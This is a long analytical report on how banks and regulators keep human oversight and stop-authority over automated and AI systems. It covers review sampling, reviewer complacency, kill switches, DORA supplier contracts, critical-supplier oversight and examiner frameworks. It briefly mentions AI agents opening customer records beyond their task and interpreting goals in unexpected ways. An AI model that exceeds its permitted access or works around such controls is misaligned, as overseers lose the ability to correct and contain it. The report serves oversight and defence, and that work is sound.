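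Following a generic model had some justification because it was more accurate. For loans, leaving out gender and nationality cut accuracy from 92% to 85%, although the researchers had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high. Participants had only a few euros at stake, and none faced a sudden fault or a deadline. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human oversight does not reliably filter out bias, but little evidence of how an overseer would handle an emergency.

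In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A bank can provide both. It needs to record the outcomes of overrides, as well as the overrides themselves, to tell whether the problem lies with the model or with its loan officers. If the officers overturn 20 refusals and 18 of those borrowers repay, the model probably needs fixing, but if only five repay, the officers need retraining.

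After surveying 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms, the policy scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people could not do the job these policies gave them, and that the policies lent legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it, which few banks could do for their own reviewers.

### Reviewing 50,000 decisions a day

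Suppose a bank's AI system screens 50,000 payments a day and decides whether to release each one. If a reviewer needs three minutes to check a decision, checking a day's decisions takes 2,500 hours. At seven hours per reviewer, the bank needs 358 people on duty each day. If the system runs every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, the bank has to employ about 590.

Few banks would pay for that, so suppose this one checks a random sample of 300 payments a day, which takes three people. If each decision has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a sample of n decisions contains at least one error is:

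1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate | Expected errors per day | Chance that a sample of 300 contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3% |

A small sample is enough to find a common fault. The loan system in the earlier example wrongly refused a fifth of its applicants, so a random sample of 20 files would have included at least one wrongful refusal 99% of the time. But if an error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the payments bank would wait an average of 34 days for one to appear in its sample, and the system would have made about 170 such errors by then. To have a 95% chance of including one on any given day, the bank would have to check about 30,000 payments that day, which would take more than 210 reviewers.

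These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, her chance of catching the rare error on a given day falls from 3% to 1.5%.

### Errors too rare to notice

If one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 140 payments a day will see an error about once every 71 working days. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.99% of the time. Most people would struggle to stay alert in that job.

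Better AI can make human reviewers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting, cites an earlier study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". In that study, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced ones. This evidence comes from hiring, but payment screening gives reviewers even less to hold their interest.

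In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, according to The Parliament Magazine. The operator had the authority to brake, but the car alerted them only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which was too late for them to act.

More warnings would not necessarily help, since Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of them with one click. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, instead advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, in a non-binding June draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). But a diligent reviewer of a nearly perfect system would have almost the same record as a lazy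 one. A bank could tell them apart by planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer caught. If it planted one in every 100 payments, each reviewer would get about seven a week.

### Checking outputs or owning the process

Generative AI is harder to review than a payment filter. The FSB points out that a small change in a prompt's wording can significantly change a language model's output, and that sometimes there is no verified answer to compare the output with. A reviewer checking a summary of a 60-page loan file may need to read the whole file, which takes much longer than three minutes.

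Bank of England and FSB executives have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to the Risk.net report *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they did before using the technology. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also called a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic" and suggested that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be necessary. She raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

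An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps in a single task, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). If it had to wait three minutes for approval at each of 200 steps, it would spend ten hours waiting. Reviewing only the final result would be quicker, but the reviewer would not see whether the agent had opened customer records it didn't need.

Banks have reached the same view, although they have an interest in not paying for hundreds of reviewers. At roundtables with regulated firms in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar discussion among members from banks, technology companies and universities, who gave personal opinions rather than Bank policy. One member thought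 errors may become difficult to detect as banks use more AI, and that banks may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. Members also discussed whether agents might act too fast for traditional escalation, including kill switches.

Making someone responsible for the whole process is sound, but it doesn't stop a faulty system. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations for agentic AI remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). At the payments bank, one executive would answer for the data, the model, its limits and its results, which gives her a good reason to pay for proper tests. But TSB's chief information officer also answered for a whole process, and he knew too little about the subcontractors it depended on. If a bank stops checking individual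 outputs, its executive has even more need for automatic limits, an alarm and the power to suspend the system.

### Where approval is worth the delay

The FSB still wants humans to approve some agent actions. Its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". An experienced manager can often guess where a new employee will go wrong but is less likely to guess where an agent will, so it makes sense to have the agent stop for approval before it does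 anything serious.

Human approval is practical when it covers few actions. If 250 of the bank's 50,000 daily payments exceed $100,000, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, the bank needs 12 reviewers instead of 358. A 20-minute delay rarely matters for a payment that large, but a mistaken transfer may be impossible to recover. The FSB's June draft suggests human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a set value. The bank should also apply the limit to combined payments, or an agent could send $300,000 to one account in four payments of $75,000.

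People may also be worth consulting on difficult cases. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable when a credit application is ambiguous. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment believed they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. Their results give some reason to doubt this, but the researchers had deliberately given them the same information as the models. A loan officer who can phone the applicant and ask about a gap in income can get information the model lacks, so the officer's override is more likely to improve the decision.

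There is much more evidence that people review routine actions badly than that they approve high-stakes ones well. TSB's board had only one migration to approve and knew how much depended on it, yet it relied on a single paragraph about the supplier's readiness. Approval is a useful check only if the approver has independent information, enough time to study it and the freedom to refuse.

### Matching the intervention to the speed

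A person watching a running system can stop it in time if the damage builds up slowly enough. The payments bank handles about 35 payments a minute if they arrive evenly. Suppose a faulty update makes the system release every payment without screening it. If someone stops the system after ten minutes, about 350 unscreened payments will have gone out, compared with about 8,300 after four hours.

The bank can also give a human overseer more time by holding every released payment for 15 minutes before sending it. A person who stops the system and the queue within ten minutes then prevents all the damage. This wouldn't work for instant payments, which customers expect to arrive in seconds, so the bank would need automatic limits for those.

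| Speed and volume | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|
| Damage builds up within seconds, as in a trading loop | Automatic limits stop the system, and a person decides whether to restart it |
| Thousands of small decisions a day that the bank can correct later | Alarms on overall results, random samples to find common errors, and a person who can suspend the system |
| An agent that takes hundreds of steps per task | Limits on its tools and access, with human approval before the most serious steps |
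| A few large or irreversible actions a day | Approval of each action by someone with time and independent information |

The evidence is strongest for automatic limits on fast systems, because Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the fault. The advice on AI agents rests mostly on arithmetic and regulators' judgement, since there is little experimental evidence on how well people supervise these agents.

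Suspending a system can also do damage. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system. The FSB's draft allows for a more gradual response, in which people take over the system's work in stages. The payments bank could let the system keep releasing payments under $1,000 to accounts the customer has paid before, and hold the rest for its staff. It would have to work out beforehand how many payments its staff could handle.

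## Stopping a system that a supplier runs

Banks buy many of their automated systems, and the supplier often runs them on its own computers. A bank that wants to stop such a system may need help from the supplier, whose staff also serve other customers.

Supervisors in the EU, Britain and the United States hold a bank responsible for any function it outsources. Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm that relies on outside technology must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for obeying the law. US agencies took the same position in joint guidance in 2023. Being responsible for a supplier's system doesn't give a bank the ability to stop it, so supervisors also expect banks to obtain certain powers over their suppliers by contract.

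### What a bank can demand by contract

A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract with a supplier, so that is the best time to ask that the supplier be able to suspend the service at the bank's request. DORA requires the bank to check at that stage that the supplier is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

DORA sets minimum terms for every technology contract. Stricter terms apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance. In that case, the bank and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights to enter the supplier's premises and to inspect and audit the supplier. An auditor could check, for example, whether the supplier has ever tested its shutdown control. If an inspection would affect the rights of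 other clients, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract work that supports a critical function, and under what conditions. The bank must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would leave it unable to monitor the work.

DORA's rule on notice is less useful for AI. It requires a supplier to report any development that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. A new version of an AI model could be as fast and as reliably available as the old one but make different decisions. The supplier might reasonably think it had nothing to report, so a bank that wants notice of new versions should negotiate a separate clause.

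When something goes wrong, the supplier must help the bank either free of charge or at a price fixed in advance, which at least prevents an argument about fees during an emergency. The bank must be able to end the contract in four situations:

- The supplier has significantly breached the law or the contract.
- Monitoring has revealed circumstances, such as a material change at the supplier, that could alter how the service performs.
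- The supplier has shown weaknesses in managing its technology risks.
- The arrangement prevents the supervisor from supervising the bank effectively.

The bank must also document, test and review an exit plan for critical functions. It has to identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

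Nearly all of these terms help a bank leave a supplier rather than stop a system. ESMA expects firms that use another company's trading algorithm to obtain a right to have the supplier suspend the service immediately, but the mandatory terms do not include such a right. The bank can still act on its own side, since a separate article of DORA requires financial firms to design their network connections so that they can cut them instantly to keep a problem from spreading.

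### A bank, a software vendor and a frontier developer

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 disputes a day from customers who don't recognise a card payment. It buys an AI agent from a software vendor to handle them. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the payment and either refunds the money or refuses. The vendor built the agent on a frontier developer's model, which runs on computers the developer controls. The bank has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the bank has none with the developer.

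The developer then replaces the model with a new version, and the agent starts wrongly refusing a fifth of all disputes. The table shows what each company could do. It assumes that the bank controls the agent's access to its records and payment system, and that the developer sees all the vendor's traffic as coming from a single account. Real contracts vary on both points.

| | Bank | Software vendor | Frontier developer |
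|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop | The agent's access to customer records and refunds | The product, at one bank or at all of them | The new version of the model, or the vendor's whole account |
| Cannot stop | The product at other banks, or the model | The model in other companies' products | This bank's disputes alone |
| Can see | Refund rates, complaints and the agent's actions in the bank's systems | The disputes and instructions sent to the model, and its answers | The vendor's traffic and what changed in the model |
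| Cannot see | What changed in the product or the model | What changed inside the model, or which refusals customers later proved wrong | Whether any refusal was wrong |
| Customers meanwhile | This bank's customers wait for its staff | Customers of every bank where the vendor stops the product wait | Users of other products may lose a service that was working |

The bank has the best evidence that something is wrong, because its refund rate has fallen. The developer is best placed to know why, but it cannot tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one. Information therefore has to pass through the vendor in both directions.

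That takes time. Disputes arrive at about 83 an hour if they are spread evenly over the day. If the bank asks the vendor to act, the vendor asks the developer, and each takes two hours to respond, the agent decides another 333 disputes and wrongly refuses about 67 customers. If the bank itself cuts off the agent's access within ten minutes, the agent wrongly refuses about three. The bank can do this without knowing which company caused the fault, but only if it kept control of the agent's access when it installed the product, instead of leaving the vendor to manage it.

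Cutting off the agent stops the wrongful refusals but leaves the disputes undecided, so the bank still needs employees who can decide them.

Going back to the old version of the model would help customers more. The vendor can do that only if the developer still offers the old version, or if the model's weights are public and the vendor has kept a copy. The bank could ask the vendor to use only versions that will remain available for, say, 90 days after a replacement appears. The vendor would then need the same promise from the developer.

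The developer might also stop the model when the bank wants it to keep running. It could withdraw a version because of a security flaw, or suspend the vendor's account because another of the vendor's customers misused it. DORA's terms on notice and transition bind the vendor, which has a contract with the bank. They protect the bank against a sudden withdrawal only if the vendor has obtained similar terms from the developer, and a small vendor may have little chance of getting them.

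### An outage lasts hours, an exit takes months

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. Amazon traced the fault to an automated program that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. Two copies of the program interfered with each other and left an address record empty. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but other services that depended on the database did not fully recover until more than 14 hours after the fault began. Amazon then switched the program off worldwide until it could fix the fault.

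No bank could have switched that program off, and presumably few knew that it existed. An exit plan would not have helped either, because moving a bank's systems to another supplier takes months or years and the outage was over by the evening. TSB, for example, spent more than two years preparing to leave Lloyds' computers.

To get through an outage like this, a bank needs a fallback that is already running or that its staff can start within minutes. It might keep a copy of the service in another region, though some of Amazon's services in other regions also depended on Virginia. It might have a second supplier already connected, or enough people to do the urgent work by hand. DORA requires contingency measures of this kind alongside the exit plan, and an examiner concerned about the next few hours should ask about them. By October 2026, US and European regulators were asking banks about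 AI agents and cyber recovery plans (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*).

For the dispute agent, a second supplier would mean a second model. The vendor might be able to switch the product to another developer's model in an hour, but the new model may apply the same instructions differently and refuse different customers. Unless the bank has already tested the product with that model, it won't know whether the replacement is any better than the faulty system. A tested backup also goes out of date whenever either developer releases a new version.

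Exit plans are better suited to slow problems, such as a supplier heading for bankruptcy or one whose service gets worse each quarter. Preparing one can also reveal a weakness that matters in an emergency, such as the only complete record of past disputes being on the vendor's computers.

Failures at suppliers are fairly common across the industry. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Chambers' *ESAs publish first annual report on major ICT related incidents under DORA* puts the share that began with a failure at an outside supplier at about 29%, which would be some 980 incidents. At those rates, an average firm would report such an incident about once in 19 years. That average is misleading for a large bank, which runs far more systems than a small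 insurance broker. The direct effect on clients was generally limited, so most of these incidents were much milder than a day without access to an account.

### How the EU oversees critical suppliers

A bank can negotiate with a small vendor but has little influence over a supplier like Amazon. DORA therefore also lets authorities directly oversee critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system because so many financial firms depend on them.

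The three European Supervisory Authorities, ESMA and its counterparts for banking and for insurance and pensions, choose these suppliers. They consider how much damage a large failure by the supplier would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Reliance through a subcontractor counts, so a frontier developer could qualify even if banks reached its model only through software vendors.

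The European Supervisory Authorities announced their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. They had collected the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and given those they considered critical a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Their *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the data company Bloomberg and the consultancy Accenture. None is a specialist AI developer. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the authorities may already be able to examine some of those services.

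One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If the supplier withholds information or resists an inspection, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would pay up to €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, which is about half a percent of its annual turnover.

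A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face the penalty. It only has to explain its reasons, although the lead overseer can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. Inspections outside the EU, such as those of suppliers in the United States, require the supplier's consent, and the authorities of the country concerned must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

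DORA does contain a power to stop the use of a supplier, as a last resort. The process has several steps:

1. The lead overseer issues recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection.
2. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not.
3. The supervisors of the banks that use the supplier tell them about the risks. If a bank does not deal with those risks, its supervisor warns it that an order may follow within 60 days.
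4. The supervisor can order the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the supplier has addressed the risks. If necessary, it can order the bank to end the contract.

If each step takes the full time allowed, the order comes about seven months after the inspection. Supervisors could move faster, since most of these periods are maximums, but once they issue the order they must give the bank enough time to adjust its contracts and carry out its exit plan. The process is designed for a supplier that persistently refuses to fix a known weakness, and it would be too slow to stop an agent that has just started refusing valid disputes.

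The order also applies to the bank, not the supplier. If a supervisor ordered the bank in the example to suspend its use of the developer's model, the model would keep running for everyone else. DORA gives no authority the power to make the developer turn it off.

Specialist AI developers may come under this oversight. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the authorities designated none and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise says this could happen eventually.

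A supplier can also apply for designation under DORA, and the authorities have six months to decide. A developer might do this to reassure banks that are nervous about buying from it. Designation also brings obligations. For example, a developer based outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms in the EU may no longer use its services.

### Britain and the United States

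In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the regulators' recommendation. HM Treasury (2024) expected to designate only a few, because the regime is meant for risks to the whole financial system. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* records that the first four designations, of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, took effect on 13 July 2026. None of the four is a specialist AI developer. More designations may follow, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

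The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee these suppliers, but only for the services that matter to the financial system as a whole. Their rules set the outcomes they expect a supplier to achieve, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026). British law also lets the regulators direct a critical third party to do or stop doing something. On paper this power is stronger than any in DORA, because the regulators can direct the supplier itself instead of working through each bank. The regime is new, so there is little evidence of how the regulators would use this power in an emergency. Business Quarter reports that the EU and British authorities signed a memorandum in January 2026 on cooperating in this work, which makes sense because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are on both the EU and British lists of critical suppliers.

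The United States has no public list of critical suppliers, but the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal agencies regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or the service starting, whichever comes first. Congress had in mind work such as sorting cheques and posting interest, but the Act also covers "statistical, or similar functions". An agency could plausibly argue that this includes deciding card disputes, though a developer that contracts with the bank's supplier rather than with the bank might disagree.

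The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers much of the same ground as DORA's contract rules. It addresses planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and termination, and suggests that banks negotiate audit rights, limits on subcontracting and help moving to another supplier. US banks can depart from this guidance, but EU banks are legally required to include DORA's mandatory terms in their contracts.

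In their guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and other US agencies acknowledge that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have it validated and monitor its results. For the dispute agent, the bank could at least replay a few hundred past disputes whose correct outcome it knows and compare the answers. Repeating this test every week might reveal a new version that nobody had told the bank about. The guidance does not formally apply here, because it excludes generative and agentic AI. Its short passage on vendor products also omits the 2011 version's useful instruction to have contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable.

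### Too few suppliers to switch to

A bank with an exit plan may still have no other supplier to move to. More than 65% of UK organisations rely on the same four cloud providers, according to a Treasury figure reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Risk managers and regulators see this concentration as a barrier to resilience, according to *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026). Few companies develop frontier models, and nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

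Concentration also weakens contract terms, because a supplier that a bank cannot leave has little reason to grant it audit rights or 90 days' notice of a new version. The 2023 US guidance suggests that banks with limited bargaining power negotiate as a group.

Buying from two vendors is another option, but both products may depend on the same model. Suppose any one model is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If a bank uses two products built on different models, and the models fail independently, both are unavailable together for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year:

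0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes

If both products use the same model, the bank loses both for the full 44 hours. The true figure for different models would probably be above 13 minutes, because two developers may rent computers from the same cloud provider. DORA requires a bank to consider whether its suppliers are closely connected, so the bank should at least ask each vendor which model its product uses and where that model runs.

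Supervisors answer the objection with direct oversight. If no single bank can leave a supplier or bargain with it, public authorities can inspect it on behalf of all the banks. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) justifies the British regime on the grounds that a failure at a shared supplier could affect many firms or markets at once.

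This kind of oversight is well suited to the risk that a supplier will fail. Inspectors with access to Amazon's systems could conceivably have asked what would happen if two copies of the address program interfered with each other, a question no single bank was in a position to ask. Oversight is less suited to a supplier's system that is running but making bad decisions, because the overseers' main task is to keep services available. A developer under such oversight would probably face more questions about preventing outages than about how quickly it could withdraw a faulty model.

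Concentration also makes it harder for supervisors to use their last resort, ordering a bank to suspend a service. Before doing so, an EU supervisor must consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's operations. If hundreds of banks depended on one developer's model and had no tested alternative, it almost certainly would. The developer would face the same difficulty in withdrawing a faulty version, since protecting one bank's customers from wrongful refusals could also halt fraud checks at many other banks. Withdrawal would be much easier if those banks could return to an earlier version, which the developer can make possible by keeping the old version running for a while after each release.

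## How examiners test intervention authority over AI in banks

An examiner usually first sees a bank's AI controls in documents. A policy names someone who can stop the system and a contract sets out the supplier's duties, but both may be untested. During 2026, US examiners made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, and federal and state supervisors each published a guide to examining it.

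### What examiners ask

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises a June Reuters report on the questions the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks. Examiners pressed hardest on higher-risk uses such as lending, checking customers' identities and screening payments against sanctions lists. They asked what technical limits banks had placed on their models, how they organised human review and whether they had a kill switch. They also asked which people or roles could step in during a failure, and wanted to see documented backup plans.

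A bank can answer most of these questions by pointing to a document, and it can truthfully say it has a switch even if nobody has ever tested it. An examiner would learn more by asking how long a stop takes and when someone last tried one.

Examiners also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met standards comparable to the bank's own, and how the bank would disentangle itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised. Another concern was whether AI tools were using information without authorisation. This is partly a privacy matter, but it also bears on intervention, because a bank has good reason to restrict an agent that opens customer files outside its task. The bank will only notice this if it logs what the agent reads.

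By October, regulators were asking more about AI agents. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported for Reuters in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, whether they used Chinese-developed technology, and whether they used AI agents in cyber defence. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

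An agent that defends a bank's network is hard to stop safely during an attack, because suspending it may be what the attacker wants. The bank therefore needs people or older software ready to take over at once. With Chinese models, where the model runs matters more for intervention than where its developer is based. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can shut it off without help, but if the model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank can only cut its own connection.

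Reuters relied on unnamed sources, three for the June report and six for the October one. Their accounts are plausible because the OCC later published a framework that covers much of the same ground. But they are weak evidence of how consistently examiners ask these questions or which answers satisfy them. In June the agencies were mainly gathering facts and had not required any particular practice.

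Examiners had little written material to work from. According to Cain's *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US supervisors agree on common examination methods, had not issued a handbook on AI governance. Cain adds that many banks already use AI inside products they bought for other reasons, such as fraud monitoring, often with little visible change for the user. Such a bank could answer honestly about its kill switches and still omit systems it doesn't know use AI.

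### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, was the agency's first guide for examiners on banks' use of AI. The title is misleading because "superintelligence", in writing on AI safety, usually means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term would cover a loan-scoring model. In practice the guide is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance on models excludes those systems.

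The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The last column of this table approximately matches them to the six parts of intervention authority. The OCC does not make this match itself.

| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | Closest part of intervention authority |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do, who may use it, and when a person should review or suspend it | Defined power and trigger |
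| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | None directly, but it affects how strong the others should be |
| Control | Human approval, monitoring, data and cybersecurity | Technical means |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Named holder |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while it keeps working | Technical means and fallback |
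| Assurance | Tests, records and audits of the controls | Evidence |

Morrison Foerster explains that, under the Purpose pillar, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, before deployment and again after a material change. For an agent that pays invoices, the document might rule out changing a customer's contact details. If the agent changes them anyway, the person watching it has a clear reason to act, even if that change was harmless.

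#### Rating a system by what it can do

Examiners are to tailor their work to the importance of each use of AI. The OCC suggests that a bank might base its ratings on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank has handed to the system. The framework includes an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers.

Suppose a bank uses one AI model in three departments. In the first, it drafts payment instructions and a clerk types them in. In the second, it enters the payments itself and a clerk approves them. In the third, it sends the payments without approval. The model has the same error rate in all three, but a mistake in the third department costs money before anyone sees it. A rating based on technical sophistication would put all three uses in the same tier.

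The same reasoning applies to changes. If the bank raises the agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $25,000, the model stays the same but the largest possible mistaken payment becomes 25 times as big, so the bank should rate the agent again. Other factors in the framework include reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, the breadth of the agent's permissions and how far other systems depend on it. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight of these, because it determines how much the bank can still recover if it stops the agent late.

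#### Monitoring, suspension and recovery

In the framework, human-on-the-loop oversight needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, and a bank can have one without the other. An analyst may be able to disable an agent from her own screen but need her manager's permission to do it. A head of payments may be authorized to suspend the agent at any time but have no login for the system that runs it. An examiner who asks only whether a human monitors the agent will miss both problems.

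Banks may match the level of human involvement to the system's operating volume as well as to its consequences and autonomy. This is sensible because people review thousands of routine decisions badly. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that makes 6,000 payments a day and gets 99.95% of them right makes three mistakes a day. Its accuracy rate would be the same whether these were three small overpayments or three transfers that emptied a customer's account.

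For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, continue the work, recover, escalate the problem and remedy any harm. This part of the framework comes closest to requiring a working kill switch. It covers more than suspension because a bank can pass a test of suspension and then fail at recovery, for instance by restarting an agent that still has the fault.

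The OCC also includes outside agents that connect through the bank's own channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in to move money. The bank can refuse the connection but cannot switch off the agent, and it may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

#### What the framework asks of banks

The OCC's framework for examiners places no formal requirements on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, meaning how much of it they are willing to take. The wording is cautious throughout, and most of the suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

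Such guidance is not legally binding, but banks typically comply closely with it (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*), so its practical effect is likely to be larger than its legal status suggests. Compliance departments that know what examiners will be reading have good reason to prepare answers. The risk is that they prepare documents without working on the bank's actual ability to suspend a system, since the framework doesn't specify how fast a suspension should be or how often it should be tested.

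The OCC had some reason to leave out such figures. It expects to revise the framework regularly as the technology changes, and a fixed limit of, say, five minutes would be far too long for a trading agent and needlessly strict for one that drafts letters. But the OCC could have asked each bank to set its own limit and measure itself against it, as a trading firm must with its order limits.

### State, international and Singaporean guides

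The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state supervisors' joint body, published its guide on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC. The guide is for use at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to Targeted News Service. It therefore covers companies that no federal bank examiner visits. Pape describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

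Asking every bank for the same documents makes banks easier to compare. An examiner can see, for example, that one bank tests its switch each quarter and another never has. But banks can prepare for a published list, so an examiner should not reveal some choices in advance, such as which dates she will check.

The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026 is more specific than the OCC's framework about when an agent must seek approval. But the Board cannot inspect banks, so its guidance has an effect only where national supervisors or banks adopt it.

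The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would have firms list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The OCC's approach gives less weight to complexity. Reliance is a good addition because it predicts how hard a system will be to stop. A bank that still has forty clerks who can process payments relies on its AI agent much less than a bank that has let them all go, even if the two agents are identical.

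### What banks report about their own controls

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned in mid-2026 to deploy agents that could work for hours without human intervention, according to Tolomia. In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, the bank described the identities, permissions and circuit breakers used to control agents.

These are fairly ordinary security measures, and each has a use in an emergency. If an agent has its own identity, such as a separate login, the bank can trace its actions and cut it off without cutting off anything else. Permissions limit which records the agent can open and how much it can spend, so the bank can restrict it by removing a few permissions. A circuit breaker here automatically halts the agent when its activity passes a limit, much like the throttle on a trading algorithm. A bank commenting on an authority's draft guidance has an interest in presenting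 its controls well, so the letter is better evidence of what a large bank considers feasible than of how reliably the controls work.

Smaller banks may be less confident. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 bankers about their preparations for AI. Kill-switch protocols were named as the least-prepared area by 34% of them, and failure reporting by 38%.

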